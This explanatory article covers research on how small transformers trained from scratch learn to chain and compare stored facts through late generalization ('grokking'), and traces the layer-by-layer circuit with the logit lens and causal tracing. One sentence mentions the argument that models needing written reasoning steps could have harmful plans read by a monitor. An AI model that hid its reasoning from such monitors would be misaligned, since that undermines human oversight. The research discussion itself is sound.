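# How grokked transformers chain and compare stored facts, and why only comparison generalizes

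## What does it mean for a transformer to reason over facts it has stored?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Training stores many facts in its weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and a user can often retrieve one by starting a sentence and letting the network finish it. In implicit reasoning, the network combines two or more stored facts into an answer that follows from them, in a single run and without writing out intermediate steps. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied how transformers learn to do this in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, by training small networks from scratch on a small world of invented facts. The networks learned both to chain facts and to compare them, though only after very long training. They could then compare facts that had never appeared in a training comparison, but they failed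 to chain facts that had never appeared in a training chain.

### Atomic facts and inferred facts

Wang and colleagues call a single stored statement an atomic fact. An inferred fact is one that follows from two atomic facts by a fixed rule. The network trains on all the atomic facts and some of the inferred ones, without being given the rule. It is then tested on whether it can complete inferred facts that were missing from its training data.

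One such rule is composition. "Barack's wife is Michelle" and "Michelle was born in 1964" together give "Barack's wife was born in 1964". Each atomic fact here is a triple of an entity, a relation and another entity, and the rule reads

(h, r1, b) and (b, r2, t) ⟹ (h, r1, r2, t)

where h is the head entity (Barack), b the bridge entity (Michelle) and t the tail entity (1964, since years count as entities too). A two-hop query supplies h, r1 and r2 and asks for t. The bridge appears in neither the query nor the answer.

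The other rule is comparison. Its atomic facts are triples of an entity, an attribute and a value, such as "Maria's age is 31" and "Tom's age is 45". The query includes the attribute and the two people but not their ages, just as the earlier query left out Michelle. The answer is one of three labels, which for age would be "younger", "contemporary" or "older".

Both tasks take two lookups, but only composition requires them to happen in order. Maria's age and Tom's age can be looked up in either order or at the same time. In composition, the second lookup has to wait until the first has produced Michelle, the person whose year of birth is needed.

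### Layers that run once

The waiting matters because of how a transformer computes. Text enters as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In most of the synthetic experiments, each entity and each relation is one token, so the Barack query has three tokens, "Barack", "wife" and "birth year". The network turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the row through a stack of layers in a fixed order. The vector at each position after a layer is called the hidden state, and S[5, r1] usually denotes the hidden state after layer 5 at the position of the token r1.

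*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes two operations inside each layer. The first, attention, gathers information from other positions and adds it to the vector at the current one. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the decoder-only transformer as the standard design of the GPT, Gemini and Claude models. In this design, a position can draw only on itself and the positions before it, so the "wife" position has access to "Barack" but not to "birth year". If the network works out Michelle at the "wife" position, attention must carry that result to the last position, where the network produces the answer.

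After attention, a feed-forward block processes each position separately. Ferrando and colleagues present this block as a memory of keys and values:

FFN(x) = Σᵤ g(x · kᵤ) vᵤ

Here x is the incoming vector, each key kᵤ is a pattern to match against it, g is a simple non-linear function, and each value vᵤ is a vector that the block adds in proportion to how strongly its key responds. If some keys respond to "Barack" together with "wife", and their values point towards "Michelle", the block holds that atomic fact. In a real network, a fact may well be spread over many keys. After the last layer, the network converts the final position's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the token with the highest score is the answer. One run from tokens to scores is called a forward pass.

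The main constraint on reasoning over stored facts is that a transformer's layers don't share weights. In *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues gave the feed-forward block the same weights at every position but different weights in every layer. Each layer also runs only once per pass, so a fact stored only in layer 2 can be looked up only there. Suppose the network identifies Michelle in layer 4, but her birth year is stored only in layer 2. Layer 2 ran before Michelle was identified, and later layers, such as layer 6, don't store the fact. Layers add to the vectors instead of overwriting them, so later layers can use whatever layer 2 retrieved, but they can't go back to look up something new. Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, trace the difficulty to this lack of shared weights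 between layers.

Chaining is still possible if the network stores the second fact, or a second copy of it, deeper than the layer where the first lookup finishes. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe a case where the chain breaks because the first fact is in block 20 and the second is in block 10. They reason that if facts were scattered evenly over the layers, the order would be right about half the time, so accuracy should be near 50%, or higher if some facts have several copies. Near-zero accuracy on a class of chains must therefore have a more systematic cause than an unlucky arrangement of facts.

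### Writing the steps out

A language model can get around the constraint by writing out the intermediate answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Once it has written "Michelle", that word becomes an input token for the next forward pass and enters at the first layer, so the facts in every layer are available again. Balesni and colleagues ask the same question with and without this step. In their example, a fictional Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. Asked step by step for the birthplace of Russ's spouse, the model can first write that Russ is married to Hay, and then it only has to look up where Hay was born. Told to answer directly, it has to produce "Showing" without mentioning Hay.

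Li, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reasoning in Large Language Models*, formally distinguish explicit from implicit reasoning. For a question x, explicit reasoning generates a series of textual steps y₁, …, y_T and then draws the answer from a distribution that depends on x and those steps. Implicit reasoning replaces the textual steps with internal states h₁, …, h_L and outputs only the answer. Their survey also counts methods that insert extra tokens with no readable content as implicit reasoning. Kohli and colleagues limit the term to reasoning within a single forward pass. This narrower definition fits the experiments on stored facts.

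Implicit reasoning, which happens without written steps, matters for practical reasons. *Grokking of Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, the slides for a study by Wang, Yue and colleagues, calls it the default mode of large-scale training and argues that it determines how well a model learns structured facts and rules from its data. A model that cannot combine stored facts must store many conclusions separately, and correcting one fact will not update the conclusions that depend on it. Implicit reasoning also matters for oversight. Balesni and colleagues argue that if models need written steps even for two-hop questions, they may also need them for complicated harmful plans, and a monitor could read those steps.

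### Knowing both facts and still failing

The work started from a puzzle about language models. A model can name John Lennon as the performer of "Imagine" and Yoko Ono as John Lennon's spouse. But if it is asked for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", with no room for intermediate steps, it may well get the answer wrong. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) collected hundreds of cases in *Hopping Too Late* in which a model answered each hop correctly in isolation but got the combined question wrong.

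Press and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models* (2023). They defined the compositionality gap as the share of questions for which a model gets both hops right but the composed question wrong, and found that it does not close as models grow. Wang and colleagues started from that finding and asked whether more data and computation could ever close the gap or whether the architecture prevents it. Later work has weakened the premise but left the question about the architecture open. Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025), in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, found that the gap shrinks with model size but persists, and Greenblatt, in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, reports moderate accuracy from newer models.

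Ordinary language models are poorly suited to answering this question. "Yoko Ono" appears near "Imagine" in plenty of text, so a model may correctly name her as the spouse of the song's performer without recalling John Lennon. Biran and colleagues tried to screen out such shortcuts by deleting part of the query. If a model still answered "Yoko Ono" to "the spouse of Imagine is", they discarded the example. That helps, but nobody can search an entire training corpus for every place that states the answer. When the facts are invented and the network is trained from scratch, the experimenter knows exactly which combinations it has seen.

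### ID facts and OOD facts

That control makes it possible to separate two sorts of atomic fact. An ID fact (for "in-distribution") appears in training on its own and also goes into building inferred facts for training. An OOD fact ("out-of-distribution") appears in training on its own and in no training inference. A toy world of five people, Anna, Boris, Clara, David and Elif, is enough to show the difference. It has four ID facts:

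- Anna's teacher is Boris.
- David's teacher is Boris.
- Boris's landlord is Clara.
- Boris's teacher is Elif.

And two OOD facts:

- Clara's teacher is Elif.
- Elif's landlord is Boris.

The network trains on all six facts. It also trains on three of the four chains that the ID facts allow: Anna's teacher's landlord is Clara, Anna's teacher's teacher is Elif, and David's teacher's teacher is Elif. The fourth, David's teacher's landlord, is held out for testing. In *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025) label each two-hop query with two letters, one for each hop in order, using I for an ID fact and O for an OOD fact.

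| Query | Path | Type | In training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's teacher's landlord | Anna → Boris → Clara | II | yes |
| David's teacher's landlord | David → Boris → Clara | II | no |
| Elif's landlord's landlord | Elif → Boris → Clara | OI | no |
| Boris's landlord's teacher | Boris → Clara → Elif | IO | no |
| Clara's teacher's landlord | Clara → Elif → Boris | OO | no |

An OOD fact here is one that the network has trained on and can recall, such as that Clara's teacher is Elif, but that was never used as part of an inference in training. In machine learning, "out-of-distribution" usually describes data unlike anything in training. Ye and colleagues, however, draw both kinds of fact from the same entities and relations, and Elif appears in both lists above. The same split works for comparison, where an OOD fact might be the age of someone whose age was never used in a training comparison.

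Systematic generalization means applying a learned rule to known facts that the rule was never applied to in training. Wang and colleagues test it for composition with OO queries, in which both hops are OOD facts. Answering the held-out question about David shows weaker generalization, because each of its two facts already appeared in another chain during training. Kohli and colleagues suggest that obscure facts are a real-world counterpart to OOD facts, since they may be stated in a model's training text but never used there to answer a reasoning question.

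### Grokking

Even the weaker achievement comes surprisingly late in training. When a network fits its training data perfectly but still fails on new examples, practitioners ordinarily conclude that it has memorized the data and see little point in continuing. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, kept training. One of their tasks was division modulo 97, which is arithmetic on the numbers 0 to 96 where results wrap around and every division by a non-zero number has a whole-number answer. They gave a small transformer half of the division table and held out the other half. Each number was an arbitrary symbol, so the network could learn only from the pattern of the table.

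Accuracy on the training half was close to perfect in under 1,000 optimization steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights). On the other half, the network showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000 steps, and its accuracy came close to perfect only near a million. Power and colleagues gave the name "grokking" to generalization that appears long after a network has fitted its training data.

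The delay was typical when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the two accuracy curves rose more or less together. For some operations, the network never generalized within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Asking a model for David's teacher's landlord is like asking it to fill in a missing cell of the division table. The model has seen each of the facts involved, but not this combination of them. Wang and colleagues believe they were the first to observe grokking in reasoning over stored facts.

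## How were the experiments built, and what did they find?

Wang and colleagues' composition task is a much larger version of the five-person world. They generated a graph of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity got 20 relations, chosen at random, and each of those led to another random entity. That makes 2,000 × 20 = 40,000 atomic facts. Because the graph is random, no fact helps predict any other, so the network has to memorize all 40,000.

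### The composition data

Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 95% of the facts (38,000) to the ID set and the other 5% (2,000) to the OOD set. A later study of the same task, *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), uses a graph of the same size and splits its facts in the same proportions.

The split assigns facts, not entities, to the ID and OOD sets. An average entity has 19 outgoing ID facts and one outgoing OOD fact. In the toy world, Elif's landlord was an OOD fact, and Elif never served as a bridge in training. In the full graph, an entity like Elif would have about 19 other outgoing ID facts and would be the bridge in well over a hundred training chains. So if the network fails on an OOD chain, it isn't because the entity is unfamiliar as a bridge.

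Any of the 38,000 ID facts can be the first hop of a chain, and on average about 19 ID facts lead on from the entity it reaches, so there are about 38,000 × 19 = 722,000 chains made only of ID facts. Wang and colleagues put a random share of these into training, set by φ, the number of inferred training facts divided by the number of ID atomic facts. In the main experiment φ is 7.2, so the network trains on 7.2 × 38,000 = 273,600 chains, or about 38% of the possible ones. An average ID fact is the first hop in about seven training chains and the second hop in about seven others.

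The ID test uses chains from the remaining 62%. Each of the 2,000 OOD facts leads to an entity with one outgoing OOD fact on average, so there are about 2,000 chains for the OOD test. Kohli and colleagues, who rebuilt the dataset at the same size, report nearly 2,000 OOD test questions and 3,000 ID test questions. The graph also contains about 76,000 chains that combine an ID fact with an OOD fact. Wang and colleagues didn't train or test on these, but later studies tested on them.

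The training loss counts only the prediction of the final token, which is the entity that a fact or a chain leads to. The data doesn't label a chain as following from two other facts, so the network could memorize all 313,600 training examples as unrelated items.

### The comparison data

The comparison task has 1,000 entities, 20 attributes and 20 possible values. Every entity has a random value for every attribute, which makes 20,000 atomic facts. This time the split is 90% to 10%, or 18,000 ID facts and 2,000 OOD facts. On average, two of an entity's 20 facts are OOD, so they never appear in a training comparison.

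Each value is its own token, so nothing in the input shows that 31 is less than 45. The network has to learn the order of the 20 values from the three answer labels. With φ again at 7.2, there are 7.2 × 18,000 = 129,600 training comparisons. The 20 values form only 20 × 20 = 400 ordered pairs, so each pair comes up over 300 times on average, which is ample evidence for the order.

| | Composition | Comparison |
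|---|---|---|
| Entities | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Facts per entity | 20 (from 200 relations) | 20 (one per attribute) |
| Atomic facts | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| ID facts | 38,000 | 18,000 |
| OOD facts | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Possible inferences from ID facts | about 722,000 | about 16.2 million |
| Inferences in training (φ = 7.2) | 273,600 | 129,600 |
| Possible inferences from OOD facts | about 2,000 | about 198,000 |

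Comparing Maria with Tom and comparing Tom with Maria count as separate questions. Training covers under 1% of the possible ID inferences for comparison and 38% for composition. But each inference uses two facts, so in both tasks the average ID fact appears in 2 × 7.2 = 14.4 training inferences.

### What guessing would score

In composition, a network that guessed entities at random would be right once in 2,000 tries (0.05%), which is about one correct answer on the OOD test. It could do a little better by using the last relation in the query. Each relation appears in about 200 of the 40,000 facts, so if the last relation is "landlord", the network could guess only among known landlords. Guessing this way would raise accuracy to about 0.5%, or ten correct answers.

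Guessing works far better on the comparison task. Two values drawn at random from 20 are equal 5% of the time, and the other 95% splits evenly between "smaller" and "larger", so a network that always answered "smaller" would score 47.5%.

A network can score even higher by retrieving the first entity's value, ignoring the second entity, and giving the likelier answer. If the first value is the lowest of the 20, "smaller" is right 19 times in 20, while for a value near the middle the better answer is right about half the time. Averaged over all 20 values, this strategy scores 72.5%, so a comparison score must be well above that to show that the network is using both facts.

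### The network and its training

Wang and colleagues used the same network design for both tasks, a decoder-only transformer in the style of GPT-2, trained from random weights. It has 8 layers, 768-dimensional hidden states, and 12 attention heads per layer, each of which gathers information from other positions separately. By the usual count of 12 × 768² weights per layer, the layers hold about 57 million weights in total.

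The network's size doesn't force it to find the rule, because it has plenty of room to memorize the answers. Identifying one entity among 2,000 takes about 11 bits, so the answers to all 313,600 composition examples take roughly 3.4 million bits.

The optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is AdamW. The settings are:

- learning rate 10⁻⁴, reached over 2,000 warm-up steps
- 512 examples per step
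- weight decay 0.1, a steady pull of the weights towards zero

Wang and colleagues released their training command, which keeps the learning rate constant after the warm-up, along with the data, the notebooks that generate it, and saved copies of the networks from different points in training. No run took longer than 96 hours on NVIDIA A6000 or A100 GPUs, so a university group can repeat the work.

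At 512 examples per step, one pass through the composition data takes about 613 steps.

### Composition: late success on ID chains, none on OOD chains

After about 14,000 steps, or about 23 passes through the training data, the network's accuracy was over 99% on both the atomic facts and the training chains. Its accuracy on unseen ID chains had not exceeded 9.2%, which is well above guessing but suggests that the network had mostly memorized its training chains.

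Wang and colleagues kept training the network, and its accuracy on the unseen ID chains kept rising. It reached nearly 100% after roughly 700,000 steps, which is about 50 times as many as the network had needed to fit the training data and more than 1,100 passes through the same examples. By then, the network could answer questions like the one about David's teacher's landlord.

Accuracy on OOD chains stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues extended the run to 2 million steps and saw no sign of improvement.

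| Composition, φ = 7.2 | About 14,000 steps | About 700,000 steps | 2 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic facts and training chains | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Unseen ID chains | at most 9.2% | close to 100% | close to 100% |
| OOD chains | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The OOD facts are among the atomic facts that the network recalls with over 99% accuracy, so missing knowledge can't explain the zero score on questions that chain them. Balesni and colleagues estimate that an unlucky arrangement of facts across the layers can't explain it either. With about 2,000 test questions, even a weak ability to chain OOD facts should have produced a noticeable number of correct answers.

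Training for longer also seems unlikely to help. OOD accuracy stayed flat at zero through two million steps, nearly three times as many as the network needed for near-perfect ID accuracy. This doesn't prove that it would never rise, since grokking can happen long after a network has fitted its training data. But ID accuracy was already at several percent when the network had fitted the training data, so the OOD curve doesn't resemble the ID curve even at that early stage.

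### Comparison: late success on both

On the comparison task, the network again fitted the training data first and generalized much later, but this time accuracy rose on out-of-distribution comparisons as well as unseen in-distribution ones.

Wang and colleagues show this result as curves and don't give a final percentage in the text. They describe the network as generalizing systematically. They repeated the experiment with φ at 3.6, 9.0 and 12.6, and a higher ratio again made generalization faster. The only percentage they give for the comparison task, 99.3%, comes from a harder variant with different training data.

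The two tasks used the same network design and the same φ, and in both the network had never used the OOD facts in an inference. The failure in composition must therefore come from something about chaining, not from a general inability to use a fact that training presented only on its own. The scores are harder to compare, because a comparison has three possible answers and a chain has 2,000. A network that had learned the OOD facts imprecisely could still get many comparisons right, since a slightly wrong value often leads to the same label, but a chain requires the exact answer.

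### Larger networks and longer names

Having only 8 layers doesn't seem to explain the failure on OOD chains. Wang and colleagues trained larger networks on the composition task with φ at 5.4, 9.0 and 18.0, and these needed fewer steps but showed the same pattern. Changing the number of entities while keeping φ fixed didn't help with OOD chains either.

Real names are also rarely single tokens. "Michelle Obama" takes at least two, and other people share each of them. To imitate this, Wang and colleagues gave every entity a unique full name, made of a first and a last name drawn from two lists of equal length. With 50 names on each list, 40 of the 2,000 entities share any given first name. These runs used φ = 12.6.

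The more entities shared a name, the later the network generalized to unseen ID chains, though it always did in the end. OOD accuracy stayed at zero. Part of the delay may arise because a first name shared by 40 entities doesn't identify the bridge, so the network also needs the bridge's last name before it can look up the second fact. To check for the last name, Wang and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read it from the hidden state S[5, r1]. The probe's accuracy rose during training and was perfect after grokking.

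Splitting relations into several tokens made no notable difference in preliminary runs. This is unsurprising because the query always states both relations, so the network never has to infer one.

### Who has reproduced the composition result?

Several groups have found the same failure. In the closest independent replication, *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network of the same depth and width on data built the same way. The network fitted the training chains, reached perfect accuracy on unseen ID chains much later, and stayed near chance whenever the second fact was OOD. Ye and colleagues had already found a similar limit on the second hop.

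In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) worked mainly with a smaller graph of 200 entities and 20 relations, in which every entity has every relation. They used a lower weight decay (0.03) and more chains per fact (φ = 12.6). When they trained on the original kind of data, OOD accuracy again stayed near zero. Kohli and colleagues got the same result with ordinary 4-layer and 8-layer transformers on the full-size graph. Their study isn't fully independent of the founding one, since Huan Sun is an author of both.

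Zhang and Chen (2026) provide weaker confirmation in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*. They built two separate graphs of 500 entities each and drew training chains from only one. Their 8-layer transformer never got more than 1.2% of the chains in the other graph right. However, it also stayed below 32% on unseen chains in the first graph, probably because the main training set had only two chains per atomic fact there. Since the model chained even familiar facts poorly, its failure on the other graph is little evidence of how the skill would transfer.

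Wang and colleagues trained only on the answer, whereas language models learn to predict every token of a text. Zhang and Chen tested both kinds of training, and the 8-layer network failed on the second graph under both.

### Who has reproduced the comparison result?

The evidence here is thinner because, as of December 2026, nobody appears to have independently repeated the exact experiment, with two entities and three labels. Two studies come close, and both also include composition.

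The closer one is *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, by Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025). They used 1,000 entities and 20 attributes, as in the original, with a 12-layer transformer and φ = 12.6. Their queries list three or more entities and ask which has the largest or smallest value. They also held out whole entities, so an OOD entity never appeared in a training comparison on any attribute. This is a stricter test than the original, where a person with an OOD age would still appear in comparisons of height.

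When trained to give only the answer, the network answered 91% of OOD queries with three entities correctly, while random choice would score 33%. With a longer list it scored 86%. The same design scored zero on OOD chains of two facts. Pengmei and colleagues trained for at most 200,000 steps, a tenth as long as the longest run in the founding study, so their zero is weaker evidence than their comparison scores.

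They also tried Mamba, which carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention. A Mamba network with a matching number of weights had perfect ID accuracy on comparisons of five entities but near-zero OOD accuracy, below the 20% expected from picking one of the five at random. Success on OOD comparisons therefore depends on the architecture as well as the task.

Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tested chaining and comparison on facts about real places and people. They used a language model to add facts and inferences to a set of Wikipedia-based questions, because the original set had only about one inferred fact for every two atomic ones. After long training with the added data, an 8-layer transformer scored 96% on OOD comparisons and 7% on OOD chains, compared with 59% and 3% without it.

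The comparison questions used by Abramov and colleagues are much easier. They ask whether two places are in the same country, so the answer is yes or no and the network has no order to learn. The study reports the best of three runs. It defines OOD questions in one place as using facts that no training inference used, but in another as involving "entirely new combinations", which would be a weaker test. Its 96% fits the founding result, but the 91% from Pengmei and colleagues is better evidence for it.

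## How does the trained network chain two facts?

A network that answers nearly every unseen ID chain has probably learned to find the bridge and use it to look up the second fact, but accuracy alone doesn't prove this. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* describes a counterexample in a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers more than once. The network's training data included extra chains that used the OOD test facts as second hops. It became accurate on OOD chains long after it had fitted its training data, which looks like grokking, but the correct bridge didn't appear in its middle layers.

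Wang and colleagues examined their network's hidden states with two tools. The logit lens converts a hidden state into a ranking of tokens, and causal tracing measures how changing a hidden state affects the answer.

### The logit lens

The logit lens takes the step that converts the last hidden state into token scores, or logits, and applies it to a hidden state from an earlier layer. Zhang and colleagues give the formula, which for the state S[i, a] amounts to:

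p = softmax(E · norm(S[i, a]))

Here norm is the network's final normalization step, which rescales the vector. The matrix E has one row per token, and multiplying the rescaled vector by E gives each token a score. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

The vocabulary has about 2,200 tokens, one for each entity and relation, so the lens is very unlikely to rank "Boris" first by chance at the "teacher" position of the query "Anna, teacher, landlord". Wang and colleagues average 1/rank for the bridge over many queries. This mean reciprocal rank equals 1 if the bridge always comes first and 0.5 if it always comes second.

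The lens can miss information that a state contains. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, notes that the lens assumes an intermediate state is already in the format that the output layer uses. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the lens gave implausible results for the language models BLOOM and GPT Neo, and warns that a network may represent the same feature differently in different layers. So if the lens doesn't find Boris in a state, Boris may still be there in another form. This also applies to the looped network with the missing bridge.

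Finding information with the lens also doesn't show that the network uses it. The survey calls the method correlational because it reads a state without testing what the state does. Ye and colleagues could usually read the bridge from their network even before it could chain unseen facts.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing tests whether later computation depends on a particular internal state. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (Yan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes it as systematically intervening on a model's internal representations to measure how they affect its behaviour.

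The query "Anna, teacher, landlord" can serve as an example. The correct answer is Clara, because Anna's teacher is Boris and Boris's landlord is Clara. Suppose also that Anna's boss is David and that David's landlord is Elif. Wang and colleagues would then test the state S[5, r1] in three steps:

1. In the normal run, the network processes the original query and answers "Clara". The researchers record all its hidden states.
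2. In the perturbed run, they replace the token at the position they are testing with a random token of the same type, making sure that the answer changes. Replacing "teacher" with "boss" changes the answer to "Elif". They record the hidden states again.
3. In the intervention, they repeat the normal run but replace S[5, r1] with the version from the perturbed run. The remaining layers run as usual, and the researchers check whether the answer is still "Clara".

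They repeat this for many queries and define the causal strength of the state as

causal strength = number of queries whose output changes ÷ number of queries tested

A strength of 0 means replacing the state never changed the answer, and 1 means it always did. The researchers can also measure the effect on another hidden state instead of the final answer, using the logit lens to check whether that state's top-ranked token has changed.

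Causal strength counts any change in the answer, regardless of what the new answer is. If S[5, r1] holds the bridge, the intervention should replace Boris with David and change the answer to "Elif", but a change to "Anna" would count just as much. Ye and colleagues later used a stricter version of the test that requires the specific answer implied by the inserted bridge.

An older form of causal tracing corrupts the input, then restores the original hidden states one at a time to see which of them bring back the answer. In *Recall and Regurgitation in GPT2*, for example, GPT-2 gives "Paris" a probability of about 0.93 after the prompt "The Eiffel tower is located in the city of", and adding noise to the vectors for "Eiffel" lowers this to about 0.1. Restoring states shows which ones carry enough information to recover "Paris", whereas Wang and colleagues tested which states the answer depends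 on. They also replaced tokens instead of adding noise, so that the network would still receive the kind of input it had trained on.

Replacing states one at a time can miss two states that carry the same information, because replacing either one may leave the answer unchanged. The older form, which restores states instead, is less likely to miss them, because restoring either one may be enough to recover the answer. Yan and colleagues developed a method for tracing several components at once, and note that earlier studies handled one component or one layer at a time.

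### Deriving the circuit

Wang and colleagues traced a network trained with φ = 9.0, or 342,000 training chains, using a random sample of 300 of those chains. At that sample size, the standard error of a causal strength is at most about 3 percentage points, small enough to easily distinguish strong effects from weak ones.

The network answers the training chains correctly throughout grokking, so the researchers could run the same test at every stage and always start from a correct answer. But the network had already memorized these chains before it learned to generalize, so tracing them doesn't directly show how it answers a chain it has never seen. It probably uses the same route for both, since memorized answers don't help with unseen chains and it gets nearly all of the unseen ID chains right.

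The researchers measured how much each of the 21 states in layers 1 to 7, at all three positions, affects the final answer. For the circuit, they started from the nine states at layers 0, 5 and 8, where layer 0 is the input. A position can receive information only from itself and earlier positions, so there are six possible connections from layer 0 to layer 5 and six from layer 5 to layer 8.

They then removed the states and connections that didn't contribute to the answer:

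| Removed | Reason |
|---|---|
| S[8, h] and S[8, r1] | No layer comes after layer 8, so these states cannot reach the last position, where the network answers |
| S[5, h] | Replacing this state has little effect on the answer after grokking |
| Connections from S[0, h] and S[0, r1] to S[5, r2] | Changing h or r1 in the input has no effect on S[5, r2] after grokking |

Removing a state also removes its connections. Six states and five connections remain, and they make up the composition circuit:

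- S[0, h] and S[0, r1] lead to S[5, r1].
- S[0, r2] leads to S[5, r2].
- S[5, r1] and S[5, r2] lead to S[8, r2], which gives the answer.

This picture of the network is simplified. It leaves out S[5, h] because that state's effect was weak, but Wang and colleagues don't give a numerical cut-off for "weak", so the network may still use a minor route through it for some queries. If they checked only the top-ranked token at S[5, r2], they may also have missed fainter traces of h or r1 there.

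### Following one query through the circuit

In the query "Anna, teacher, landlord", h is "Anna", r1 is "teacher" and r2 is "landlord". Layers 1 to 5 do the first lookup at the "teacher" position. They combine "teacher" with "Anna" from the previous position, retrieve the fact that Anna's teacher is Boris, and leave "Boris" in S[5, r1].

The network cannot yet use "landlord" during these layers, and applying the lens at that position after layer 5 still gives "landlord". Wang and colleagues describe this as delaying the processing of r2.

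Layers 6 to 8 do the second lookup at the "landlord" position. Attention brings "Boris" from the "teacher" position, and these layers combine it with "landlord" to retrieve the fact that Boris's landlord is Clara. The final state, S[8, r2], gives "Clara" as the answer.

The two retrievals probably happen in the feed-forward blocks, since these can work as key-value memories. The tracing can't confirm this because it replaces whole hidden states, which shows where a result is but not which attention head or feed-forward key produced it.

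Zhang and colleagues tested the order of the two lookups differently, by blocking attention in a network of the same size. They stopped the last position from attending to the r1 position in three consecutive layers at a time. Blocking this attention in the lower layers had almost no effect on two-hop queries, but blocking it in layers 6 to 8 reduced accuracy to nearly zero. The bridge must therefore move to the last position in the upper layers, as expected from the circuit.

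They did the same with single facts, stopping the relation from using information from the entity. Accuracy dropped a lot when they blocked lower layers but only a little when they blocked layers 6 to 8, the reverse of the earlier result. So when the query is just "Boris, landlord", the network looks up the answer in its lower layers, but when the same fact is the second hop of a chain, the network needs it in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues conclude that the network stores such a fact twice, once in the lower layers and once in the upper layers.

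### One state for two queries

The first half of the circuit is the same computation that answers a single-fact query. The atomic query "Anna, teacher" and the two-hop query "Anna, teacher, landlord" begin with the same two tokens. Causal masking lets each position draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the "teacher" position (r1) receives nothing from "landlord". As Ye and colleagues point out, the two queries therefore produce exactly the same hidden state at r1. This is true after every layer.

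In the atomic query, the network is trained to answer "Boris" at this position, so S[8, r1] must also read as "Boris" in the two-hop query, even though the network isn't asked for an answer there. This weakens the logit lens result at r1 as evidence of chaining, because any network that has learned the atomic fact will have a readable bridge at that position by the last layer, whether or not it can chain facts.

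But training on atomic facts doesn't determine how early the bridge appears. If "Boris" became readable only after layer 8, no layers would be left for the second lookup. Through the lens, it is already readable after layer 5, which leaves three layers for that lookup, and causal tracing shows that the final answer depends on the state at that layer. Together, these results are good evidence that the network uses the bridge to reach the answer.

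Ye and colleagues tested the effect of the shared state by removing some ID facts from the training data while keeping the chains that began with them. In the toy world, this would mean leaving out "Anna's teacher is Boris" but still training on "Anna's teacher's landlord is Clara". The network could still complete the missing facts correctly.

They attribute this to the other facts that lead to the same bridge. David's teacher is also Boris, and the network does train on that fact, so its state for "David, teacher" must be readable as "Boris". Learning chains through Boris makes the state for "Anna, teacher" similar to the state for "David, teacher", so it becomes readable as "Boris" too. Ye and colleagues also use the shared state to explain why their network learned to answer unseen ID chains sooner when its training data included the atomic ID facts. Those facts limit the forms that the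 state at r1 can take, so the network has fewer to search through while it learns to chain.

### Is the bridge always at layer 5?

Three later studies of 8-layer networks also place the bridge at layer 5. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training*, Yao, Ren and colleagues (2025) repeated the analysis with the logit lens and causal tracing. They removed a state if replacing it didn't change the target's top-ranked token, and found the same circuit, with the bridge in S[5, r1].

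Zhang and colleagues used the lens to track individual tokens' probabilities across layers. By layer 5, the bridge had a high probability at the r1 position. From layer 6 on, the probability of r2 fell at the last position and that of the answer rose, which suggests that the second lookup starts in layer 6. The pattern was already present at 100,000 steps, when the network was starting to generalize to unseen ID chains, and also at the end of training.

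Ye and colleagues inserted states from one query into another at many layers and positions. The insertions worked mainly at the r1 position in the middle layers, and they chose layer 5 as their reference point. They also trained the same kind of network on chains of three facts, which have two bridges. There, they tracked the first bridge at the r1 position in layer 5 and the second at the r2 position in layer 6.

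These studies all used the same network design and nearly identical data, so their agreement is unsurprising. It shows that the result is repeatable, but not that the bridge would appear at a similar depth in a deeper network.

The location can also change with the training task. Yao and colleagues trained another 8-layer network to write out the bridge before giving the answer. It had to produce the bridge at the r2 position, and for ID chains the bridge was readable there after layer 3. The network then did the second lookup in a new forward pass.

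## Why does generalization come so long after memorization?

The circuit with the bridge at S[5, r1] describes the network at the end of training. Wang and colleagues also examined copies saved earlier, starting from when the network had just fitted its training data. Comparing them shows which parts of the circuit already existed then and which took hundreds of thousands more steps to form.

### What changes inside the network

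The bridge entity is already present while the network is only memorizing. Ye and colleagues could read it from layer 5 in 92.1% of cases during that phase, and in 98.8% once their network could answer unseen ID chains. This is unsurprising, since the same state also has to answer the atomic query.

At first, though, the network hardly uses the state at S[5, r1]. When Wang and colleagues replaced it early on, the answer rarely changed. Its causal effect on the answer then grew smoothly until it was strong. Over the same period, r2 became readable at S[5, r2]. So for "Anna, teacher, landlord", the early network has "Boris" at the "teacher" position, but its answer, "Clara", barely depends on that state. Wang and colleagues conclude that the early network has mostly memorized the three tokens together with their answer, and that the upper layers learn the second hop only gradually.

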